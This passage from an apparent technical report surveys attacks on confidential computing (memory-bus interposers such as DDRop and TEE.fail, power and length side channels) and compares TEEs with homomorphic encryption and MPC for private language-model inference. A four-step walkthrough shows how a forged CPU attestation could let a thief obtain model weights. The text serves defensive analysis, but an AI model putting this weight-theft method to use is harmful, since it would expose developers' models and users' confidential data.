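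The list of AMD flaws is longer partly because AMD's chips are easier to study. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's processors too, but Intel's method of checking its internal routing is proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published documentation and open-source code for much of its own checking process, so they studied AMD's processors.

Mishra says the first public audit of TDX, in February 2026, led to five CVEs. Her slides don't describe the flaws, and a CVE can be anything from a crash to a complete loss of secrecy, so the number can't be compared with the AMD attacks. It is still reason enough not to assume that TDX is free of such flaws. The most serious public attack on TDX so far requires access to the hardware.

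### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker with physical access can put an interposer between the processor and a memory module. Protection against this used to depend partly on the cost of the equipment, which earlier researchers had estimated at around $170,000. In 2025 and 2026, academic teams reduced that cost to the price of a cheap laptop, and then to less.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of parts | What the device does | Technologies affected |
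|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects protected addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

The first of these attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University exploited the codebook problem on a running SGX machine. They recorded encrypted data from its memory bus and matched repeated ciphertexts to the values they stood for.

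Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes what the processor reads. According to the researchers' account in The Hacker News (2025), the interposer starts redirecting protected addresses only after start-up. A processor that checks for duplicate addresses only at start-up would therefore miss the redirection. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use either method against SGX's attestation keys.

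TEE.fail extended the passive method to DDR5, which current servers use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted cryptographic keys from TDX and from SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding on. Ciphertext hiding doesn't prevent this, because a probe on the bus can still record the encrypted data. The researchers had to solder their device to a memory module and slow the bus down to suit old laboratory equipment, which an attentive operator might notice.

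### DDRop and the missing freshness check

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed both of those difficulties with an interposer that runs at the full speed of DDR5 and that an attacker can install in minutes. The $159 covers the parts for one device when built in a batch of ten, but not labour or research. The team has published its designs, so a later attacker could skip most of the research.

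The attack uses a device that makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because none of these encryption designs checks that data is the latest version. Once the device is installed, the attacker controls the rest of the attack from software. The attacker also needs control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, but doesn't need a bug in the victim's software.

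On Intel's processors, the researchers used this to get around the TDX Module, the trusted program that manages each virtual machine's page tables. The module writes empty entries into a new table before using it. When those writes are lost, the table keeps whatever data the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in physical memory, and this step works every time.

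What the attacker can do next depends on which of TDX's two integrity modes the machine uses. In logical integrity mode, which is the default, the researchers could:

- **Read a victim's private memory.** The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) says they showed this only in the default mode.
- **Switch a victim into debug mode.** The setting is encrypted with a key the attacker doesn't have, so anything the attacker writes there turns into random bits when decrypted. Each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on, and seven attempts would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 99%. The attacker can then copy the memory in plaintext and put the original data back, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged.

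Cryptographic integrity mode should stop both, because the attacker can't calculate a valid MAC for data that belongs to another virtual machine's key.

A third attack works in both modes. The researchers started their own virtual machine and changed its launch measurement, the hash that records its starting software, to that of a trusted program. The TDX Module then issued a valid report for the false measurement. The MAC doesn't prevent this because the attacker is changing the control data of their own machine. That data uses the machine's own key, so every line the attacker writes has a correct MAC.

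For a developer sending out weights, the forged measurement is the most dangerous of the three. It can cause the developer's key service to send the key to a thief's machine, so the thief doesn't have to break into the developer's virtual machine.

The effect on AMD is narrower. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's platforms, but they report the debug and attestation results only for Intel's. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also calls the impact on SEV-SNP "more limited". Old data can still do harm, as with the invoice agent's outdated bank details. But the attacker would have to discard a particular write at the right time, and the team doesn't claim to have attacked an agent this way.

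### What the chip makers say about these attacks

Intel and AMD accept the DDRop findings but say the attack is outside their threat models because it requires physical access. They responded the same way to the 2025 attacks. AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel said it would not issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, since it had stated in 2021 that its server encryption gave limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and no protection against replay.

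Intel recommends cryptographic integrity mode as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but a customer who follows this advice is still exposed to the forged measurement in DDRop. Software can't easily fix that problem, because the processor would have to check freshness.

Vendors sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD calls this attack out of scope too, but released firmware updates for it in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence. Fixing DDRop, by contrast, would require new hardware.

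All three attacks in the table affect SGX, which will eventually disappear from new servers. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX and support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Intel doesn't give security as a reason, and moving to TDX wouldn't solve the memory-bus problem because TDX has it too.

### How a broken CPU exposes weights on a sound GPU

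None of these attacks breaks an NVIDIA GPU, but an attacker can use them to steal a model that was meant for one. Suppose a developer's key service releases its weights only to an approved virtual machine with a confidential GPU:

1. The attacker starts a virtual machine with software that copies out any weights it receives, and forges the measurement of the approved software.
2. The attacker attaches a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The GPU's signed report is true in every detail.
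3. The key service checks both reports, finds nothing wrong, and encrypts the weight key for this virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in the CPU's memory, and the attacker copies them. They never have to reach the GPU.

The GPU's report can't reveal the fraud because it covers only the GPU. The key service uses the CPU's report to check what software is handling the weights, and the attacker has forged that report.

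*TEE.fail* exposed the same dependence. The paper describes confidential computing from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, but the researchers extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's technologies and did not break the GPU's own attestation. NVIDIA's GPUs are affected because, as the researchers told SecurityWeek, confidential virtual machines serve as the trust anchor for GPU confidential computing.

An attacker can do more with a stolen CPU attestation key than with a forged measurement, because they could sign a report for a machine that has no working protection. The CPU's report doesn't normally identify the GPU, so the attacker's software might also present a report from a genuine GPU in another machine.

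An attacker can also target a virtual machine that is already serving a model. A hypervisor that can read the machine's memory can copy the GPU session keys and decrypt recorded PCIe traffic. If it can also change the memory, it could probably take over the GPU's driver and make the GPU send the weights back.

Owners can make a forged report harder to use by accepting only chips on an approved list. Requiring recent firmware doesn't help against DDRop. Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust on Google Cloud is stronger, but most customers don't have a second vendor's chip checking their servers.

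### Leaks that need no decryption

Some attackers can learn secrets even when the encryption and access barriers work as designed. The best-established method is to look for repeated ciphertext. Wilke's doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck shows that an observer can learn about the plaintext by watching the ciphertext change. WireTap and TEE.fail used this method in practice by observing the memory bus.

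An operator can also measure the processor's power use. PowerHooK is a software attack that makes a victim's code run repeatedly, without the victim noticing, until the small differences in power add up to a readable signal. The researchers used it to extract bytes of an AES key. AMD considers this another way to exploit known weaknesses. It says the attack needs access to the processor's power readings to work against SEV-SNP, and points to a supported configuration of SEV-SNP in response.

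Servers also have features for sharing caches and memory bandwidth fairly between virtual machines. A malicious hypervisor can use these features to monitor how much cache and bandwidth a victim is using. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* says all the techniques in one such study fall outside the SEV-SNP threat model. So a purely software attack by the operator can be out of scope, as well as the physical attacks that chip makers exclude.

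For AI services, message length is a simpler source of information. With AES-GCM, the ciphertext is exactly as long as the text. Suppose the medical agent sends each word of its reply over the network as soon as the model generates it. An observer who expects either "benign" or "malignant" at a certain point can tell which was sent by whether the word has six or nine letters, without decrypting anything.

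The service can prevent this by padding every message to the same size. If each token averages four characters and each message is padded to 64 characters, the text takes up 16 times as much space. A reply of 1,000 tokens then takes 64 KB instead of 4 KB, which is still little data. Sending several words together also helps but makes the reply appear less smoothly.

Timing is harder to hide. An observer can estimate the length of the prompt from the delay before the first word, and the length of the reply from how long the rest takes. Gu and colleagues found a similar leak in small encrypted transfers inside the server. A service could make every reply take the same amount of time, but users would always have to wait as long as the slowest reply takes.

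These leaks threaten prompts more than weights, because a few bits can reveal a diagnosis, but the length of a message can't reveal 140 GB of weights. The exception is a leak that reveals the weights' encryption key, which is only a few dozen bytes long.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD have a reasonable defense, because they published the limits of their memory encryption years before these attacks, and protecting a whole server's memory against replay would be expensive. Intel says customers should understand the physical protection of the platforms they rely on.

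De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". A cloud provider's technicians can open any of its servers. If the protection doesn't cover physical attacks, it guards against the provider's software and people who log in remotely, but not against the provider as a whole. Customers who read only the marketing may not realise this.

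Who is right depends on which attacker the customer is worried about.

**A cloud insider** would need both physical access to the racks and control of the hypervisor to use DDRop. A technician may have only the first and an administrator only the second, so the two would have to work together, or one person would need unusually broad access. Guarded premises help most in this case, because an operator can require two people for every visit, record what they do and inspect servers afterwards. But one visit is enough to install the device, so the operator has to catch the installation as it happens or find the device later.

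A host-software attack such as Mior is easier for an insider, because an administrator could carry it out alone on an unpatched machine, and guards at the door would not prevent it. RAND's two-person rule for code changes would help if the operator also applied it to boot firmware.

**A supply-chain attacker.** De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant an interposer or swap in a modified memory module while a server is being shipped or set up. The guards would then let the device in. Operators have to inspect new hardware, but a module altered by a capable attacker may look ordinary. The attacker still needs control of the host's software once the server is running, which a supplier wouldn't normally have. Mishra tells customers that TEEs don't protect them against a nation state that can tamper with the supply chain.

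A state can order the operator to provide access, so the operator's guards won't keep it out. It may not need to touch the hardware, because an operator under orders can install malicious boot firmware and use any unpatched flaw like Fabricked or Mior. The chip makers' exclusion leaves the largest gap against this attacker, because a developer would use confidential computing abroad mainly to avoid depending on the local operator and its government.

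Guards who work for the developer would help more than guards who work for the operator. They couldn't keep the police out, but they could cut the power before anyone installed a device. That would erase the memory keys and leave the weights unreadable, provided the key service was in another country and refused to release the key again. This is one reason to take seriously RAND's advice that developers control the building as well as use confidential computing.

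Guarding a building also achieves little if the key service accepts machines outside it. An attacker could buy a server, attach an interposer at home and request the weights. Intel suggests that platform owners use their platform certificates to show which machines they control, but this helps only customers who trust the owner.

Protection is still weakest when a model is installed on a customer's own premises, because any guards there work for the customer. A developer that sends its weights to such a site is relying on memory encryption that neither Intel nor AMD claims will withstand an attack by someone with physical access to the machine.

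## Can data stay encrypted inside the processor too?

Data can stay encrypted inside the processor, but processing it this way is very slow. Two cryptographic methods let servers process data that they never hold in readable form, so the attacks on memory described above would reveal nothing useful. Homomorphic encryption lets one server compute directly on ciphertext, while secure multiparty computation (MPC) splits the data among several servers, each holding a random-looking piece. Both make a language model hundreds to tens of thousands of times slower, whereas a TEE usually makes it less than twice as slow.

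### Adding two encrypted numbers

Suppose the invoice agent needs to add 3 and 5 on a server that mustn't learn either number. The user's computer picks a secret key, here 7, and all the arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. To encrypt a number, the computer picks a random number a and a small random error e, then calculates

b = 10 × number + e + 7 × a

It sends the server the pair (a, b). Multiplying the number by 10 leaves room for the error in the last digit.

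| | a | e | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of 3 | 123 | 1 | 30 + 1 + 861 = 892 |
| Encryption of 5 | 456 | −2 | 50 − 2 + 3,192 = 3,240, shortened to 240 |
| Sum calculated by the server | 579 | Unknown to the server | 892 + 240 = 1,132, shortened to 132 |

To decrypt the sum, the user's computer calculates 132 − 7 × 579 = −3,921. It adds 4,000 to bring the result back into the range 0 to 999, which gives 79. The computer then rounds 79 to 80 and divides by 10 to get 8. The server did the addition without knowing the key or either number.

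The errors are essential. Without them, anyone who knew a few of the encrypted numbers could work out the key with ordinary algebra.

CKKS, the scheme that most homomorphic language models use, follows the same principle with polynomials instead of single numbers. One ciphertext can hold 32,768 values, and the server adds or multiplies them all at once. The results are slightly inexact, which neural networks can usually tolerate.

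### Why neural networks are expensive

Multiplying two ciphertexts produces a result with three parts instead of two, because the key gets multiplied by itself. The server has to convert this back into an ordinary ciphertext, using extra keys that the user supplies.

Multiplication also makes the errors grow. In the example, the ciphertexts contain 31 and 48 instead of 30 and 50, so their product is 1,488 instead of 1,500. The error is now 12, and the result no longer fits into three digits. Real systems start with room for far larger numbers. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text homomorphically, uses a limit of 1,763 bits. After each multiplication, the server scales the result down, which uses up some of those bits.

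When a ciphertext has little room left for further computation, the server has to refresh it with a procedure called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 19 milliseconds for one bootstrap on an H100. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B without encryption generated a whole token in less than half that time.

A language model needs a great many of these operations. CKKS has no built-in matrix multiplication (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026, *Terrazzo*), so the server has to build each one from separate multiplications, additions and rotations of the values within a ciphertext.

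Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, is even harder. These proportions determine how much attention the model gives each earlier token. Softmax calculates the exponential of every score, then divides each exponential by their total. CKKS can't calculate exponentials or divide directly, so programmers replace both operations with polynomials or repeated approximations that use only addition and multiplication.

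A polynomial is accurate only over a chosen range of inputs, and a wider range needs a polynomial with more terms. Language models occasionally produce values far larger than the rest, and the range has to include them. Developers can rotate the data to spread each large value across several numbers. One such rotation turns (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 9.7) into (4.95, −4.55, −4.85, 5.05), which nearly halves the largest value. They can adjust the model's weights to cancel the rotation, so the answer doesn't change.

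In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that softmax and similar functions took more than 70% of an earlier system's time to generate a token. They sped up softmax by combining CKKS with TFHE, a scheme that handles one value at a time but can look up any function in a table. Softmax over 1,024 scores took 44.1 seconds in CKKS and 57.9 seconds with TFHE for both the exponentials and the division. It took 22.2 seconds with CKKS for the 1,024 exponentials and TFHE for the single division.

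### The best results for homomorphic encryption

*EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) still used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Researchers have since moved on to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, timed one of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers on eight RTX 4090s, which are consumer GPUs, and multiplied by 32. This gave 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds for each output token, excluding the step that chooses the next token.

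The prompt could be up to 4,096 tokens long, but only the last 128 were encrypted. Park and colleagues assume that the earlier text isn't sensitive. In the slides for a conference talk, they give the example of a user who leaves a discussion of tea shops unencrypted and encrypts only the message saying where and when the user will be. That wouldn't suit the invoice agent, because most of its context is confidential contract and payment records.

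The slides also give much faster times on eight RTX 5090s, with 15 seconds to the first token and 1 second for each later token. The newer GPU can explain only a small part of the improvement, since You and colleagues found it less than twice as fast at bootstrapping. The slides don't break the times down, so the 1-second figure needs confirmation.

You et al. tested only prompt processing, using Llama 3 8B and 128 encrypted tokens. This took 85.3 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU and 21.6 seconds on eight. Their software automatically chooses how to divide the work among the GPUs. Better software can still save a lot of time. Theirs ran BERT-Base, a small older model, in 24.6 seconds on one A100, compared with 602 seconds reported for the system whose method they used.

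*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100. The code is public, but the draft still has placeholders where the encrypted model's accuracy should be.

Encryption also increases memory use. The KV cache of Llama 3 8B normally takes up about 134 MB for 1,024 tokens, but *Cachemir* puts the encrypted version at about 17 GB, more than a hundred times as much.

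### Splitting a number among three servers

MPC avoids most of this arithmetic by splitting each secret into shares. Suppose three servers have to add 25 and 17, again keeping only the last three digits. The user's computer picks two shares of each number at random, then chooses the third so that the three add up to that number.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 25 | 610 | 380 | 35 | 1,025, shortened to 25 |
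| Shares of 17 | 90 | 704 | 223 | 1,017, shortened to 17 |
| Each server adds its two shares | 700 | 84 | 258 | 1,042, shortened to 42 |

The shares held by any two servers still reveal nothing about the numbers, because the missing share could be anything from 0 to 999. The servers can add the numbers, or multiply them by a public number such as a published model's weight, without communicating, because each server can do the calculation on its own shares.

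Multiplying two secrets does need communication, because each server's share of one number has to combine with the other servers' shares of the second. The usual solution is to prepare random numbers in advance. Suppose the servers already hold shares of a = 40, b = 9 and their product c = 360, and no server knows the numbers themselves. They then:

1. reveal 25 − a = −15 and 17 − b = 8 to each other, which gives nothing away because a and b are random;
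2. calculate shares of c + (−15 × b) + (8 × a) + (−15 × 8), using the shares they hold.

The shares add up to 360 − 135 + 320 − 120 = 425, which is 25 × 17. The servers can't reuse a, b and c, because the differences between the revealed values would show how the secrets differ.

A language model needs many such exchanges, especially for softmax and other functions that involve comparisons. The servers can process many values together, but each layer can't start until the one before it finishes. If each of 32 layers needed 20 exchanges and each exchange took 10 milliseconds, network delay alone would add 6.4 seconds per token.

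The volume of data is also large. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about 285 GB of traffic for one earlier system, Iron, and 60 GB for another, BOLT. At 10 gigabits per second, transferring that data takes almost four minutes for Iron and 48 seconds for BOLT.

### The best results for MPC

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reduced the traffic by giving two servers special keys in advance, which let each server compute its share of a function by itself. For BERT-large, an older model with about 340 million parameters, a 128-token input took about 3.0 seconds and 2.4 GB of traffic. It also used 37 GB of keys. The keys work only once, so the next request needs another 37 GB, and the 3.0 seconds doesn't include the time to generate and deliver them.

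Results for larger models are older and inconsistent. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* gives five to eight minutes per token for LLaMA 7B, with a system called BumbleBee taking eight. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 832 seconds (almost 14 minutes) for BumbleBee and 200 seconds for another system, PUMA.

Some systems combine the two methods. *CryptoGen* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplications and MPC for functions such as softmax, which MPC can calculate more efficiently.

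### Whose secrets the methods protect

In all the homomorphic results above, the server holds the weights in plaintext. These methods protect a user's prompts from the company that runs the model, but they don't hide a developer's weights from a data centre. To do that, the developer would have to encrypt the weights too, and every multiplication by a weight would then be between two ciphertexts, which takes more computation.

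MPC can hide weights by splitting them into shares, as it does with other data, but Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default. Fan and colleagues describe PUMA and BumbleBee as protecting both the user's input and the model, which may be one reason those two systems are slower.

### Comparison with TEEs

The table compares times per token for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, starting with Zhu and colleagues' results for one request at a time on an H100.

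| Method | Time per token | Compared with an ordinary H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary H100 | 7.56 ms | 1 |
| H100 with confidential computing | 8.11 ms | 1.07 times as long |
| Homomorphic encryption, eight RTX 5090s (slides) | 1 s | About 130 times |
| Homomorphic encryption, eight RTX 4090s | 33 s | About 4,400 times |
| MPC, PUMA | 200 s | About 26,000 times |

Even the largest single-GPU loss reported earlier, 39% of throughput, only makes the work take 1.6 times as long. Homomorphic encryption is therefore two to four orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary GPU, and MPC more than four. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of homomorphic language models by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, also puts the gap at about four orders of magnitude. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", and many surveys share it.)

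The confidential H100 would take 1.6 seconds to generate a 200-token reply. Homomorphic encryption would take between 3 minutes and almost 2 hours, and PUMA would take about 11 hours.

This comparison is unfair in several ways. The homomorphic systems used eight GPUs, so counting total GPU time would make them look about eight times worse. An ordinary or confidential GPU can also serve dozens of users at once, which would widen the gap further. But engineers have spent years tuning ordinary serving programs, while the cryptographic systems are research prototypes, and BumbleBee's times come from CPUs. The methods also protect different things, since a TEE can hide weights as well as prompts but exposes both if the hardware's protections fail.

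Some of the cryptographic systems also perform a simplified version of the task. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What has to be true | What happens if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and the user keeps the key secret | Anyone who recorded the ciphertext can read it |
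| MPC | The servers don't pool their shares | The servers that collude can reconstruct the data |
| TEE | The hardware and firmware work as designed, and nobody has tampered with them | The operator can read the data |

The security of CKKS depends on how hard it is to recover a key from calculations that contain small errors, like those in the first example. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this at the sizes in use. Relying on this difficulty requires a much narrower assumption than trusting a complicated processor and its firmware.

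Whether the assumption behind MPC holds depends on who runs the servers. Two servers in the same cloud would give little protection against that cloud's operator. Two companies in the same country might both receive an order from its government.

Most of these systems also assume that server operators follow the instructions and only try to learn from the data they receive. A dishonest operator could run a cheaper model or return a false answer, and encryption alone wouldn't reveal it. Attestation can at least show which software is running. Fan and colleagues treat prompt length and running time as public, so an observer could still learn something from both.

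Agents add a difficulty because they must act on the model's output. With homomorphic encryption, only the user's computer can decrypt the model's request to search a database or send an email, so that computer would have to run the tools and encrypt their results for the next step. *SoK*, a different 2026 survey by Yaluhin, found no design that keeps both document retrieval and answering confidential from beginning to end.

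### Using a TEE for part of the work

A compromise that needs less computation is to keep the sensitive part of a calculation in a TEE on the CPU and send the rest to an ordinary GPU. *SecureInfer* (2025) does this and generates 8.44 tokens per second. It takes about twice as long as the GPU alone but is 4.7 times faster than running everything in the TEE.

*SpliTEE* (2026) combines Intel TDX with a GPU and adds random noise to hide the prompt from the GPU. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it generated 800 tokens in up to 36 seconds, compared with almost 83 seconds inside TDX alone. The noise makes the prompt harder to reconstruct but hides it less completely than encryption would.

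Both systems are far faster than homomorphic encryption or MPC, but they still depend on the CPU's hardware, so they remain exposed to the hardware attacks that purely cryptographic methods avoid. Their baseline for comparison is a TEE on a CPU. A confidential GPU would probably be faster than either system, so these hybrids are most useful on machines without one.
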